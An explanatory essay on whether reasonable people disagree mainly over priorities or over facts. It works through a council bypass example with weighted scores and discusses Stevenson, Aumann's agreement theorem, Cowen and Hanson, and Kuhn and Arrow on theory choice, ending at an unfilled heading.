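# Do Reasonable People Disagree Mainly Because of Their Priorities or Because of the Facts?

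## The claim and what it means

One common explanation for why informed, fair-minded people disagree is that they accept much the same facts but have different priorities. For example, they may all care about liberty and safety but differ over which to give up when the two conflict. A rival explanation is that they disagree about the facts, especially about what a policy or action would cause. Which explanation is right matters in practice, because more evidence can settle a disagreement about consequences but may do nothing to settle one about what is most important.

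### Two councillors and a bypass

Suppose a town council has to decide whether to build a bypass or leave the road as it is. Two councillors, Adams and Baker, score both options from 0 to 10 on journey time, the survival of a wood along the route, and cost, with a higher score for a cheaper option. They agree that the bypass scores 9, 2 and 3 and the existing road scores 3, 9 and 8.

Each councillor then gives each criterion a weight, so that the three weights add up to 1, multiplies every score by its weight and adds up the results:

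total = (weight of time × time score) + (weight of woodland × woodland score) + (weight of cost × cost score)

In the weighted-sum model, a person multiplies an option's score on each criterion by the weight they give that criterion, then adds the results. Adams puts 0.7 on journey time, 0.2 on woodland and 0.1 on cost. The bypass then totals 6.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 7.0, against 4.7 for no bypass, so Adams votes to build. Baker uses the same scores but weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which give the bypass 3.6 against 7.6 for no bypass, so Baker votes no.

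The two councillors could instead share the same weights, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and differ about one fact. Adams believes the road would hardly harm the wood and scores the bypass 6 on woodland. Baker still scores it 2.

| Case | Councillor | Weights (time, woodland, cost) | Woodland score of bypass | Bypass total | No-bypass total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts, different weights | Adams | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 2 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
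| | Baker | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 2 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Same weights, different facts | Adams | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| | Baker | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

The two quarrels would look the same from the public gallery, because Adams supports the road and Baker opposes it in both. An ecologist's survey could end the quarrel in which the councillors have the same priorities, but it would not help in the one where they already accept its findings.

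The ecologist could change a *factual belief*, a belief about how things are or what an action would cause, which evidence could support or undermine. A *value* is something a person holds to be worth having or protecting, such as the wood. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, define values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. A *priority* is how important one value is to a person when it conflicts with another, and a *weight* is a number that expresses a priority. *Common ground* is what the parties accept and know that they both accept, including meanings and shared aims as well as facts. *Residual disagreement* is what remains once they accept the same relevant facts.

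A *crux* is a claim that would change a party's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. When the weights match, the woodland score is a crux for both councillors, because their votes flip at a score of about 2.3. When the weights differ, it is not a crux for Adams, who would build the road even if it scored 0 on woodland. Baker would support the road only if it scored above about 8.7, which would mean leaving the wood nearly untouched. At that point the values barely conflict, and priorities affect a decision only when values conflict.

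The model simplifies real disagreements in two ways. A woodland score of 2 combines a factual estimate of how many trees would be felled with a judgement of how bad that loss would be, so even the "facts" columns include some value judgement. A weight also means little apart from its scale. If a 10 on journey time stood for two minutes saved instead of twenty, Adams would have good reason to lower its weight without caring any less about traffic.

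### Stevenson: disagreement in belief and in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson drew a similar distinction in *Ethics and Language* (1944) and in a 1948 essay, "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement", which opens the collection *Facts and Values*. Stevenson (1963) writes that two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. Two people disagree in attitude when one favours a thing that the other favours less or opposes, so that both attitudes cannot be satisfied, and neither is content to leave it there. Stevenson's example is two men planning dinner, one of whom wants a restaurant that the other dislikes.

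A disagreement about attitudes can itself be a disagreement in belief. For example, if two people argue about whether most voters will favour a new tax, they have different beliefs about the voters' attitudes, and a poll would show who is right.

People can disagree about the facts while sharing the same priorities, or disagree about priorities while accepting the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates this with two medical researchers. They may both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment would work. Or they may agree that two treatments would each cure a different disease, but disagree about which disease should get the limited money.

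Most moral arguments involve disagreement in both attitude and belief. In Stevenson's main example, a union wants higher wages and the company refuses, and the two sides may also disagree about the cost of living or what the company can afford. Stevenson argues that the disagreement in attitude still determines which beliefs are relevant and when the argument ends. The wage level of fifty years ago is irrelevant because it is unlikely to change either side's attitude. If the company agrees to raise wages, the union will drop the question of living costs even though the two sides still disagree about it.

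This does not support the view that priorities lie behind most disagreement, because attitudes often depend on beliefs, as Stevenson stresses. A child stops wanting to touch a live coal on coming to believe that it burns. So a disagreement in attitude can come entirely from a disagreement in belief, and the attitude that governs an argument may result from a factual mistake. In the lower half of the table, Adams and Baker have identical weights, but one favours the road and the other opposes it because their beliefs differ.

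Stevenson's "disagreement in attitude" is also broader than a difference in priorities. It includes conflicts of interest and of taste, which people don't usually mean when they say that reasonable people have different priorities. The union and the company might rank fairness and prosperity in the same order and still each want the money.

Later philosophers have questioned whether a difference of attitude is enough for disagreement. According to *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, two people disagree only if their attitudes differ and, given some project they share, the difference gives at least one of them a reason to change their attitude. Adams and Baker disagree because their council must make a single decision, whereas councillors in two distant towns can weigh woodland differently without disagreeing. The account fits the cases that matter here, in which people have to act together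 or at least want to reach a common answer.

Stevenson was also an emotivist: he thought words such as "good" and "wrong" serve largely to express and influence attitudes. People can use the distinction without accepting emotivism. A philosopher who thinks there are moral truths can say that Baker's weights are correct and Adams's are mistaken, and still grant that the ecologist's survey would not reveal the mistake.

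### The same values in a different order

Differences in priorities would explain little if people valued wholly different things. The idea that people mostly value the same things but rank them differently has a well-known source in *The New Rhetoric* (1958), a study of argument by Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca. They held that many audiences share most values, and that a particular audience is distinguished by how it ranks them. People have to rank their values because they cannot pursue all of them at once.

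One of their illustrations is a pair of thinkers who ranked certainty and importance differently, though neither dismissed the value the other put first. Isocrates thought a reasonable opinion about useful matters was better than exact knowledge of useless ones. The French philosopher Jules Lachelier gave up one thesis subject for a narrower one because he thought a limited subject was more serious.

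According to the theory explained in ICAR's *Values 1*, an entry in a scholarly dictionary of argumentation, if two factual judgements contradict each other, at least one is false and can be thrown out. But two opposed value judgements can each have good arguments behind them, and the parties can only rank the values concerned. *The New Rhetoric* still does not let a speaker ignore a value that the other side brings up. The speaker may subordinate or reinterpret it, but rejecting all values together means abandoning discussion for force.

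The social psychologist Milton Rokeach based a survey on a similar idea. According to *Values Theory and Research*, a reference article on the field, he wanted to compare people's commitment to a single set of values, which he believed to be universal, across places and times. His 1973 survey asks people to rank eighteen goals in life, such as freedom and equality, by importance, and then to do the same with eighteen ways of behaving, such as honesty. Everyone ranks the same items, so answers can differ only in their order.

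A ranking of priorities contains less information than a set of weights. With the original scores, where the bypass gets 2 on woodland, a councillor with weights of 0.6 for journey time, 0.3 for woodland and 0.1 for cost scores the bypass at 6.3 against 5.3 and votes to build it. A councillor with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores it at 5.7 against 5.8 and votes against it. Both rank journey time first, woodland second and cost third, so a ranking survey would show no difference between them, although they accept the same facts and vote on opposite sides.

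The shared list may represent less agreement than it seems to. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca themselves thought that values such as justice or the good win universal assent only while their content stays vague. Once someone specifies what justice requires, only particular groups still agree. If two people both tick "equality", one may mean equal treatment by the law and the other equal incomes. Some people who seem to rank the same value differently may therefore be using the same word for different values.

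### Two claims that are easily confused

"Reasonable people disagree because of their priorities" can mean two different things. The *residual claim* is that any disagreement that remains once people share the facts comes from their priorities. The *frequency claim* is that most actual disagreement between reasonable people is of this kind.

The residual claim is nearly a matter of logic. In the weighted-sum model a conclusion depends only on scores and weights, so two people who use the same scores and reach opposite conclusions must have different weights. We can establish this without observing any councillors. It does assume that both people do the sums correctly, consider the same options and add up merits in the same way. Someone who treats felling an ancient wood as forbidden whatever the benefits is applying a rule rather than a large weight, although it is natural to call that a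 priority too. The claim also assumes that both people agree on the facts, which people who have read the same evidence may not do.

No such argument supports the claim that most disagreements come from priorities. That claim is about the world and could be false. Milton Friedman held the opposite about economic policy, tracing most disputes to different predictions. Stevenson argued that it is logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs, make no error and still differ in attitude because of temperament, early training or social position. On whether this happens often, he wrote, "I shall not presume to say". He allowed that the contrary assumption, that agreement in belief will always bring agreement in attitude, is a useful working rule because it keeps people looking for the beliefs on which they differ, but he saw no evidence that made it probable.

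Much confusion comes from treating the frequency claim as more certain than it is because the residual claim is nearly certain. A related mistake is to conclude that priorities explain a dispute because the two camps' priorities differ. Suppose Adams has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores the bypass 6 on woodland, while Baker has weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and scores it 2. Adams's totals are 6.9 for the bypass and 5.8 against, so Adams votes for it. Baker's are 5.0 and 6.4, so Baker votes against it. If Baker accepted Adams's woodland score, the totals would be 6.6 and 6.4, and Baker would vote for the bypass. If Baker instead adopted Adams's weights but kept the old score, the totals would be 5.7 and 5.8, and Baker would still vote against it. A survey would correctly record that Baker cares more about woodland, but the split vote is caused by their different factual beliefs, because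 Baker would vote with Adams if that difference were removed.

So the frequency claim needs evidence about what would happen if people came to share the facts, which is harder to collect than opinions. People's own sense of how much they disagree is not a safe guide either. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo asked 238 American adults to rate claims in religion, morality, politics or science from definitely false to definitely true, and then to say how much they disagreed with characters whose ratings differed from theirs. The gap between the two ratings partly predicted how much disagreement participants reported. Predictions improved markedly when the researchers also counted how extreme the participant's own view was, with people who held stronger views reporting more disagreement for the same gap.

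### What the split between facts and priorities leaves out

Two people can also sort the world into different categories. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) distinguish *divergence*, how far apart two people's judgements of the same thing are, from *misalignment*, how differently they represent it. A person's *credence* in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 1, and two people's divergence on that claim is the difference between their credences. Researchers usually measure misalignment by asking people how similar various pairs of items are and comparing the patterns in their answers.

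People can hold different beliefs even when their predictions agree. Galileo and Pope Urban VIII disagreed about whether the sun or the earth lay at the centre of the universe, yet the astronomical models on the two sides predicted nearly the same positions for the planets as seen from earth, so anyone who compared only their forecasts would have concluded that they agreed. People can also disagree when the beliefs a researcher has measured are the same. Two people may both believe that scientific research produces vaccines but disagree about compulsory vaccination because only one of them trusts academic research. In any study of residual disagreement, a researcher who finds that some relevant beliefs match and attributes the remaining disagreement to priorities may have missed a factual belief that nobody asked about.

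Oktar and colleagues use "representation" broadly enough to include moral commitments, so misalignment is not cleanly separate from facts and priorities. The two-way split does leave out categorisation, as the bypass example can show. Suppose both councillors accept that the road would destroy twelve hectares of old wood and that the council would plant twelve hectares elsewhere. Adams counts the new trees as woodland and scores the bypass 6. Baker thinks planting cannot replace an old wood and scores it 2. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for both, the totals are 6.9 against 5.8 for Adams and 5.7 against 5.8 for Baker. These are the same totals as when the councillors differed about a fact, even though they now agree on how many hectares would be destroyed and planted.

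The right further facts sometimes help even here. Observers saw that the stars look the same size all year. This fitted an earth at rest among fairly near stars and a moving earth among very distant ones equally well, so, as Oktar and colleagues point out, it confirmed both sides in their views. Observations of the cycle of Venus could distinguish the theories. Adams and Baker might likewise ask whether the planted wood would hold the same species in a century. If not, Adams may well lower the score. If so, Baker can still reply that it is a different wood, and that reply is hard to class as either a factual belief or a weight.

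People also tend not to notice such differences. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable variants of meaning in the population, based on ratings of how similar things are and what features they have. Participants had a strong tendency to assume, mistakenly, that other people shared their own meanings. Some disputes that start this way are merely verbal and end once the parties agree on their terms. The dispute about the replanted wood would continue, because whichever meaning of "woodland" the council adopts decides whether it builds the road.

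## What formal theory says rational people can still disagree about

If Adams and Baker agree on every relevant fact and still vote differently, their priorities must differ. That leaves open whether reasonable people can keep disagreeing about the facts. Economists and decision theorists have shown that two idealised people who start with the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree about a fact, so any lasting disagreement between them about what to do has to come from what they value.

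### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those credences are equal.

A *prior* is the credence a person starts from before taking a given body of evidence into account. Two people have a common prior if they would give every possibility the same probability before either had learned anything. Both must then update by Bayes' rule. On learning some evidence E, a person who follows the rule discards every possibility that E excludes and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

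credence in A after learning E = (prior probability of A and E together) ÷ (prior probability of E)

The last condition is *common knowledge*. Each person must know the other's credence, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. According to Aumann, two people meet this condition if they tell each other their credences and trust each other.

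The proof is short, and Aumann called it "mathematically trivial" once the framework is in place. The two people's common knowledge leaves some possibilities open, and one person's private information divides these into groups. If it is common knowledge that this person's credence in a claim is 0.6, it must be 0.6 in every group, so the claim's probability over all the open possibilities together is also 0.6. The same argument applies to the other person's credence. Both credences therefore equal the probability of the same claim over the same possibilities, calculated from the same prior, so they must be the same.

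In Aumann's illustration, two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. The first now thinks the next toss has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, and the second thinks it has a 1/3 chance. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Each person treats the other's opinion as evidence about what the other has seen, which is different from splitting the difference. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, an online review of a later paper on the theorem, describes a coin that lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, where neither person knows which side that is. Someone tosses it twice and shows each person one of the two tosses, possibly the same one. If both see heads, both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When one of them announces this,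 the other moves up to about 94%, because the announcement may reflect a second toss.

### How an exchange of credences ends in agreement

The theorem covers people whose credences are already common knowledge. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed how credences can become common knowledge. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 2023) restates their result that if two people with a common prior keep telling each other their credences, and revise them each time, they must eventually stop changing their minds, and when they stop they agree.

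*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) illustrates the process with nine equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 9. Bob can tell only whether the true state is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}, and Carly only whether it is in {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. They are assessing the claim that the state is 3 or 4, and the true state is 1. Bob knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so his credence in the claim is 1/3. Carly knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so hers is 1/2. Suppose they take turns announcing their credences, starting with Bob.

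| Turn | Speaker | Credence | What the announcement makes public | States still publicly open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | 1/3 | The state is not 7, 8 or 9, or Bob would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | Carly | 1/2 | The state is not 5 or 6, or Carly would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Bob | 1/3 | The state is not 4, or Bob would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | Carly | 1/3 | Nothing new: the two now agree | 1 to 3 |

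Neither of the first two announcements is news to the person who hears it. Carly already knew that Bob's credence was 1/3, because it would be 1/3 whether he was in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}. Bob already knew that Carly's credence was 1/2. So their credences differed even though each knew the other's from the start.

They lacked common knowledge of each other's credences. Carly thought the state might be 4, in which case Bob would have been unsure whether her credence was 1/2 or 0. Her announcement of 1/2 removes that doubt. If Bob had started with {4,5,6}, hearing 1/2 would have left only state 4, and Bob would now be certain of the claim. Bob instead repeats 1/3, so Carly can rule out state 4. That leaves 1, 2 and 3, and she revises her credence.

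Two people can reach this kind of agreement without sharing what they know. In another example from the online review, two people each roll a fair die in private and consider whether they rolled the same number. Each has a credence of 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree from the start, and announcing their credences reveals nothing about their rolls. If one of them said "I rolled a six", the other would know for certain whether the numbers matched. Liang gives a four-state example in which both people settle on a credence of 1/2, although their combined information would show that the claim is true.

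Rational people exchanging credences can also look very unreasonable before they agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that almost any finite sequence of announced credences could be the start of a rational exchange between people with a common prior. The one restriction is that if someone expresses complete certainty, the other must agree at once. In one of their examples, the two speakers keep saying 1/4, four times in all, and then both jump to 3/4. In another, each person repeats a different number for as many rounds as you like before they suddenly agree. Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, offer a test that can show from the record of a dialogue alone that two people lack a common prior. Given the earlier result, a finite record could fail such a test only if one person refused to accept the other's certainty. A long public quarrel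 about a fact therefore does not show that the parties are irrational or that they started from different priors.

### From agreement on facts to differences in values

Suppose Adams and Baker were ideal reasoners with a common prior and kept talking. They would come to assign the same probability to every factual claim, including that the road would ruin the wood and that it would save twenty minutes. In standard decision theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the two councillors assign the same probabilities and still prefer different options, they must value the outcomes differently.

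The residual claim concerns only people who already share the facts, and the theorem gives a reason to think that ideal reasoners would come to share them. But the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson point out in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2001) that the theorem applies only when people agree on what the answer would be in each imaginable world and disagree about which world is real. Their examples are the age of a car and the correctness of quantum mechanics. The theorem doesn't cover the councillors who disagree about whether replanted trees count as woodland, because they could describe the same world in every detail and still give different answers.

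Cowen and Hanson also think the theorem can apply to morality, when people believe that moral questions have objectively correct answers. If Adams and Baker both believe there is a correct weight for woodland, each should treat the other's opinion about it as evidence, as they would with a factual question. Ideal reasoners could not then knowingly disagree about priorities either. So we can infer different values from persistent disagreement only if we also assume that another person's opinion is not evidence about values. Many people would accept this assumption, but it does not follow from the theorem.

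### Whether rational people must share a prior

Several of Aumann's other conditions can be loosened. Cowen and Hanson review results showing that people will have nearly equal credences if they are nearly, rather than completely, certain of each other's opinions and honesty. People may also have many biases, provided that they have a "rational core" that corrects for them, much as a sensible chief executive might correct for unreliable staff reports. Agreement also doesn't take impossibly long. Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people with a common prior will probably come within a small distance ε of each other after exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits of information. According to Cowen and Hanson, after about a thousand bits, two such people have less than a 10% chance of differing by more than 10%.

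People with different priors can have all the same evidence and still disagree. The main argument for common priors comes from John Harsanyi, who held that two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann noted that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily" about probabilities. But he did not think this evidence conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

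The economist Stephen Morris made the objection more forcefully. If common priors would make public disagreement impossible, a theory that assumes them will miss important features of the world, because apparently rational people often disagree in public. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, also asked why economists accepted that utilities, the numbers that measure how much a person values each outcome, are personal, but not that probabilities are. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty derives both separately for each person.

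Inferring different priorities from disagreement depends on treating priors differently from tastes. If a prior can be as personal as a taste, two rational people with the same evidence and values may still make different choices.

Faruk Gul objects that the common prior assumption may not mean anything. The models describe a prior stage, before people receive their private information. Adams and Baker never went through such a stage together, since they came to the council with decades of different experiences. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Gul considers two interpretations. In the first, the prior is only a mathematical way to represent what people now believe about the world and about each other's beliefs, so the prior stage is meaningless and so is the claim that people shared a prior. The second takes the prior stage literally, which Gul considers "distinctively non-Bayesian".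 In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (1996), Bonanno and Nehring address the same worry by trying to state what the assumption means when there was no earlier stage.

Even people who share a prior may be able to disagree knowingly. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2014) identified four further assumptions in Aumann's proof: that it is common knowledge which prior the people share, that each updates by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that each learns only true things. Lederman constructed cases in which each of these conditions holds but is not common knowledge between the people, who can then know each other's credences and still differ. For example, both may update perfectly without its being common knowledge that they do. Lederman has in mind scientists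 who have argued for decades, or jurors after a long trial, whom it seems wrong to call irrational just because they still disagree.

Rational people may therefore keep disagreeing about what to do because they have different values, have different priors, or are uncertain how the other person reasons. The theorem implies that values are the cause only if the other possibilities are ruled out.

### Whether real disputants are honest truth-seekers

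Cowen and Hanson ask whether people meet the standards they apply to others, and set aside the harder question of which priors are rational. They call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because the parties break those standards. People who are dishonest in this sense usually believe what they say.

They argue first that real people do not talk like ideal reasoners. Suppose John and Mary both see a car speed away. John says it is six years old and Mary says it is three. If John made full use of Mary's estimate, she could not predict whether his next estimate would be above or below three. In practice, she can safely predict that it will be above three. People can routinely make predictions like this, which suggests that they give too little weight to what others think.

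Cowen and Hanson explain this by what they call self-favouring priors, which are people's tendency to assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. Chance influences, such as a person's mood or how they first heard about a topic, push people's opinions apart, and each person then trusts their own. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People readily criticise such self-flattery in others, so by their own standards they should not rely on it. Cowen and Hanson add that John should be able to see that, if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary the better reasoner. Being John rather than Mary is no evidence that he is right about the car.

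Cowen and Hanson also try to estimate how many people are "meta-rational", meaning honest truth-seekers who choose their opinions as if they understood the theory and who keep to the standards that most people profess. Suppose one person in ten thousand is meta-rational, in a population of two billion, and everyone has a hundred long conversations with randomly chosen people. About a thousand pairs of meta-rational people should then have met, recognised each other and stopped having dishonest disagreements. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from some "cult-like or fan-like relationships", and conclude that very few people are meta-rational.

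The evidence for this strong conclusion is thin. The authors describe their calculations as crude and their starting points as "stylized facts", some of which may be wrong. Pairs who have stopped disagreeing might also attract little notice. A laboratory study, *Diverging Opinions* (2012), supports a milder explanation. Its participants discounted information when they learned it from other people's actions, but not when the researchers presented it directly. Its authors suggest people may be too sceptical of others' decision-making. This fits the idea of self-favouring priors, but it also suggests showing people the evidence itself would remove some of the disagreement.

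If Cowen and Hanson are even roughly right, the theorem offers little support for the claim that priorities explain most real disputes. They think meta-rational people might still honestly disagree about values. But hardly anyone is meta-rational in their sense, so real people may keep disagreeing because each overrates their own judgement of the facts. People who are informed and fair-minded in the ordinary sense can still do this.

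The theory also cannot show which cause is most common. In the forum post *Causes of disagreements*, JustinShovelain (2009) lists different evidence, different priors, limited time to think and systematic errors alongside different goals, and says most real disagreements are about facts. In the comments, Hanson asked how the author knew which cause was more common.

### Why choices cannot show whether beliefs or values differ

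Watching what people do may not reveal the source of a disagreement, because a choice can depend on both their beliefs and their values. Suppose a householder beside a river can buy a flood barrier, which is worth buying if the probability of a flood times the loss the barrier would prevent is greater than its cost. Loss and cost are measured in the same units of value, and the cost is 0.8. A householder who thinks the probability is 0.02 and the loss is 50 gets 0.02 × 50 = 1.0 and buys the barrier.

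Suppose one householder buys flood protection and a neighbour refuses. Even if we know that the neighbour's probability of a flood multiplied by the loss comes to 0.5, half the first householder's figure, we can't tell from that why they disagree. The neighbour may think a flood half as likely as the first householder does, or may think it just as likely and mind it half as much.

| Householder | Probability of flood | Loss | Probability × loss | Buys at a cost of 0.8? | Buys after accepting a probability of 0.02? |
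|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0.02 | 50 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Neighbour who differs in belief | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Neighbour who differs in values | 0.02 | 25 | 0.5 | No | No |

Changing the price does not help tell the two versions of the neighbour apart, because both would buy at any price below 0.5 and refuse at any price above it. But new evidence about the river, like the ecologist's survey of the wood, would sway only the one who differs in belief.

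A more careful observer could offer the neighbour a choice between winning £100 if the river floods and winning £100 if a ball drawn at random from a bag of a hundred is red. The prize is the same either way, so the loss from a flood seems not to affect the choice. The observer could then change the number of red balls until the neighbour has no preference. If that happened with one red ball, the neighbour's probability of a flood would be 0.01.

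But this works only if £100 is worth as much to the neighbour after a flood as it would be without one. Someone on lower ground might have no preference between £100 if the river floods and £100 if it doesn't. They may think a flood is 50% likely and value £100 at 1.6 either way, which makes each bet worth 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. Or they may think a flood is only 20% likely and value £100 four times as much when their house is under water, which makes the bets worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

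Different credences can explain the same choices if the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world. Let p be a person's credence in a state and u the value of an outcome to them in that state. Expected value is the sum of p × u over all the states. If we replace p with any other credence q that is above zero wherever p is, and replace u with p × u ÷ q, every term in the sum stays the same, so the person ranks every possible bet and action exactly as before. The economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind addressed this problem of state-dependent utility in 1983. Cowen and Hanson note in a footnote that if a prior and a set of values predict someone's choices, any other prior will predict them just as well once we adjust the values to match. They add that one could therefore regard describing people as differing in their values and information, rather than in their priors,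 as a convention of language.

When people make small bets on events that hardly affect them, it is reasonable to assume that money is worth the same to them whether or not the event happens. This assumption is less reasonable in serious disputes, where people disagree about events that matter to them. Someone who would regard the loss of an ancient wood as a disaster may value £100 differently if the wood is gone.

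To find out whether two people differ in their beliefs or their values, then, we have to ask each of them how likely they think a flood is and, separately, how bad they think a flood of a given depth would be. Their answers can be wrong or insincere, but they can separate the two neighbours in the table, which a record of their choices cannot. Even sincere answers may not separate beliefs from values completely, because what a person cares about may already have affected how likely they think a flood is.

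## How priorities can lead to different beliefs on the same evidence

Priorities can distort people's beliefs through wishful thinking, but some philosophers have argued that they also shape the beliefs of people who reason carefully. On this view, the evidence often leaves a question open, and a person can settle it only by deciding what matters more. Two people could then study the same evidence, make no mistakes, and still reach different factual conclusions because their priorities differ.

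### Kuhn on choosing between theories

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that priorities can lead to different beliefs on the same evidence even in astronomy and chemistry. His *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) lists five characteristics of a good theory. It is accurate, meaning its consequences agree with observations and experiments. It is consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories. It has broad scope, explaining more than the facts that prompted it. It is simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected. And it is fruitful, leading scientists to new findings.

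Kuhn thought that scientists share these criteria but that they often don't settle which theory to choose, because each criterion is imprecise enough that scientists can legitimately apply it in different ways, and because the criteria regularly conflict.

Both difficulties arose in the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, which put the sun there. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time relied on a stationary, central earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Simplicity favoured Copernicus only in that he needed one circle per planet, rather than Ptolemy's two, to explain the general pattern of the motions, such as why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Calculating a planet's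 position on a given date took about as much work with either system.

Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, suggests how an astronomer around 1600 might have graded the two theories.

| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very good |

Boyer-Kassem combines the grades by majority judgment, which compares the theories' median grades and, if these are equal, the grades on either side. Both medians here are Good. The tie goes to the theory whose other two grades are closer together, so Ptolemy, with Good and Fair, beats Copernicus, with Very good and Bad. If the astronomer counts simplicity twice, the middle two of Copernicus's four grades are Very good and Good, while Ptolemy's are Good and Fair, so Copernicus wins. Two astronomers who agreed on every grade could therefore back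 different theories, much as Adams and Baker voted differently on the bypass with the same scores. But the astronomers would be disagreeing about a question of fact, whether the earth moves.

Even people who judge theories by the same criterion, such as accuracy, can disagree about which theory meets it better. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in a reaction, but only the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. To judge which theory was more accurate, chemists had to decide which success mattered more, and Kuhn held that they could differ about that without breaking any rule of good science.

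### Whether one rule could combine the criteria

If there were a correct rule for weighing simplicity against consistency, at least one of the two astronomers would have broken it. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable rules and no neutral way to choose among them. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) considered the more worrying possibility that there is no acceptable rule at all.

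The argument uses a theorem about collective decisions that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow asked how a society could combine its members' rankings of several options into one overall ranking, and set four requirements:

- The method must work whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the overall ranking must put it higher.
- The overall order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two.
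- There must be no person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all four when there are three or more options.

Okasha applies Arrow's theorem about voting to the choice between theories, with criteria in place of voters and theories in place of options. Suppose three theories rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on simplicity; and C, A, B on scope. A then beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting criteria does not produce a best theory. Arrow's theorem implies that any other method that uses only rankings will also break at least one of the theorem's requirements.

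The theorem does not affect a choice between only two theories, such as Ptolemy's and Copernicus's. But scientists often have more to choose from, as when they compare many models of the climate. For these cases Okasha adapts the economist Amartya Sen's solution of using more information than rankings contain. If scientists can say that one theory has 10% less scope than another but is 15% more accurate, some rules meet all of Arrow's requirements. But many rules do, which leaves scientists in the position that Kuhn described.

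The philosopher Michael Morreau replied that the theorem does not threaten theory choice, because its first requirement is too strong for theories. A voter might have ranked the candidates differently, but a theory that is simpler than another could not have been less simple, so a rule need not handle every imaginable ranking. Okasha (2015) accepted this criticism in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* but pointed out that similar impossibility results hold under weaker requirements, and that nobody had settled whether any of them applies to theory choice. The economist John Weymark had found that a rule is possible when there are two criteria and no ties. Even then, a single criterion determines the order of at least one pair among any three theories.

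Finding a unique rule might not remove the disagreement. Boyer-Kassem shows that if scientists submit grades instead of rankings, infinitely many rules satisfy conditions like Arrow's, and only majority judgment also gives a certain protection against mistaken grades. But scientists still have to decide how much weight to give each criterion. The astronomer who counts simplicity once and the one who counts it twice could both use majority judgment and still favor different theories.

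John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to calling criteria like simplicity values, because the word suggests that scientists choose them freely. Someone who gives simplicity a large weight because they believe simple theories have usually turned out to be true is relying on a factual belief, which the record of past theories could undermine. Okasha mentions a similar view held by Elliott Sober, who argues that appeals to simplicity in science depend on background assumptions about the world. Kuhn's astronomers may therefore have differed partly in what they expected of nature, and a difference that looks like one of priorities may be partly factual.

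### James on believing truth and avoiding error

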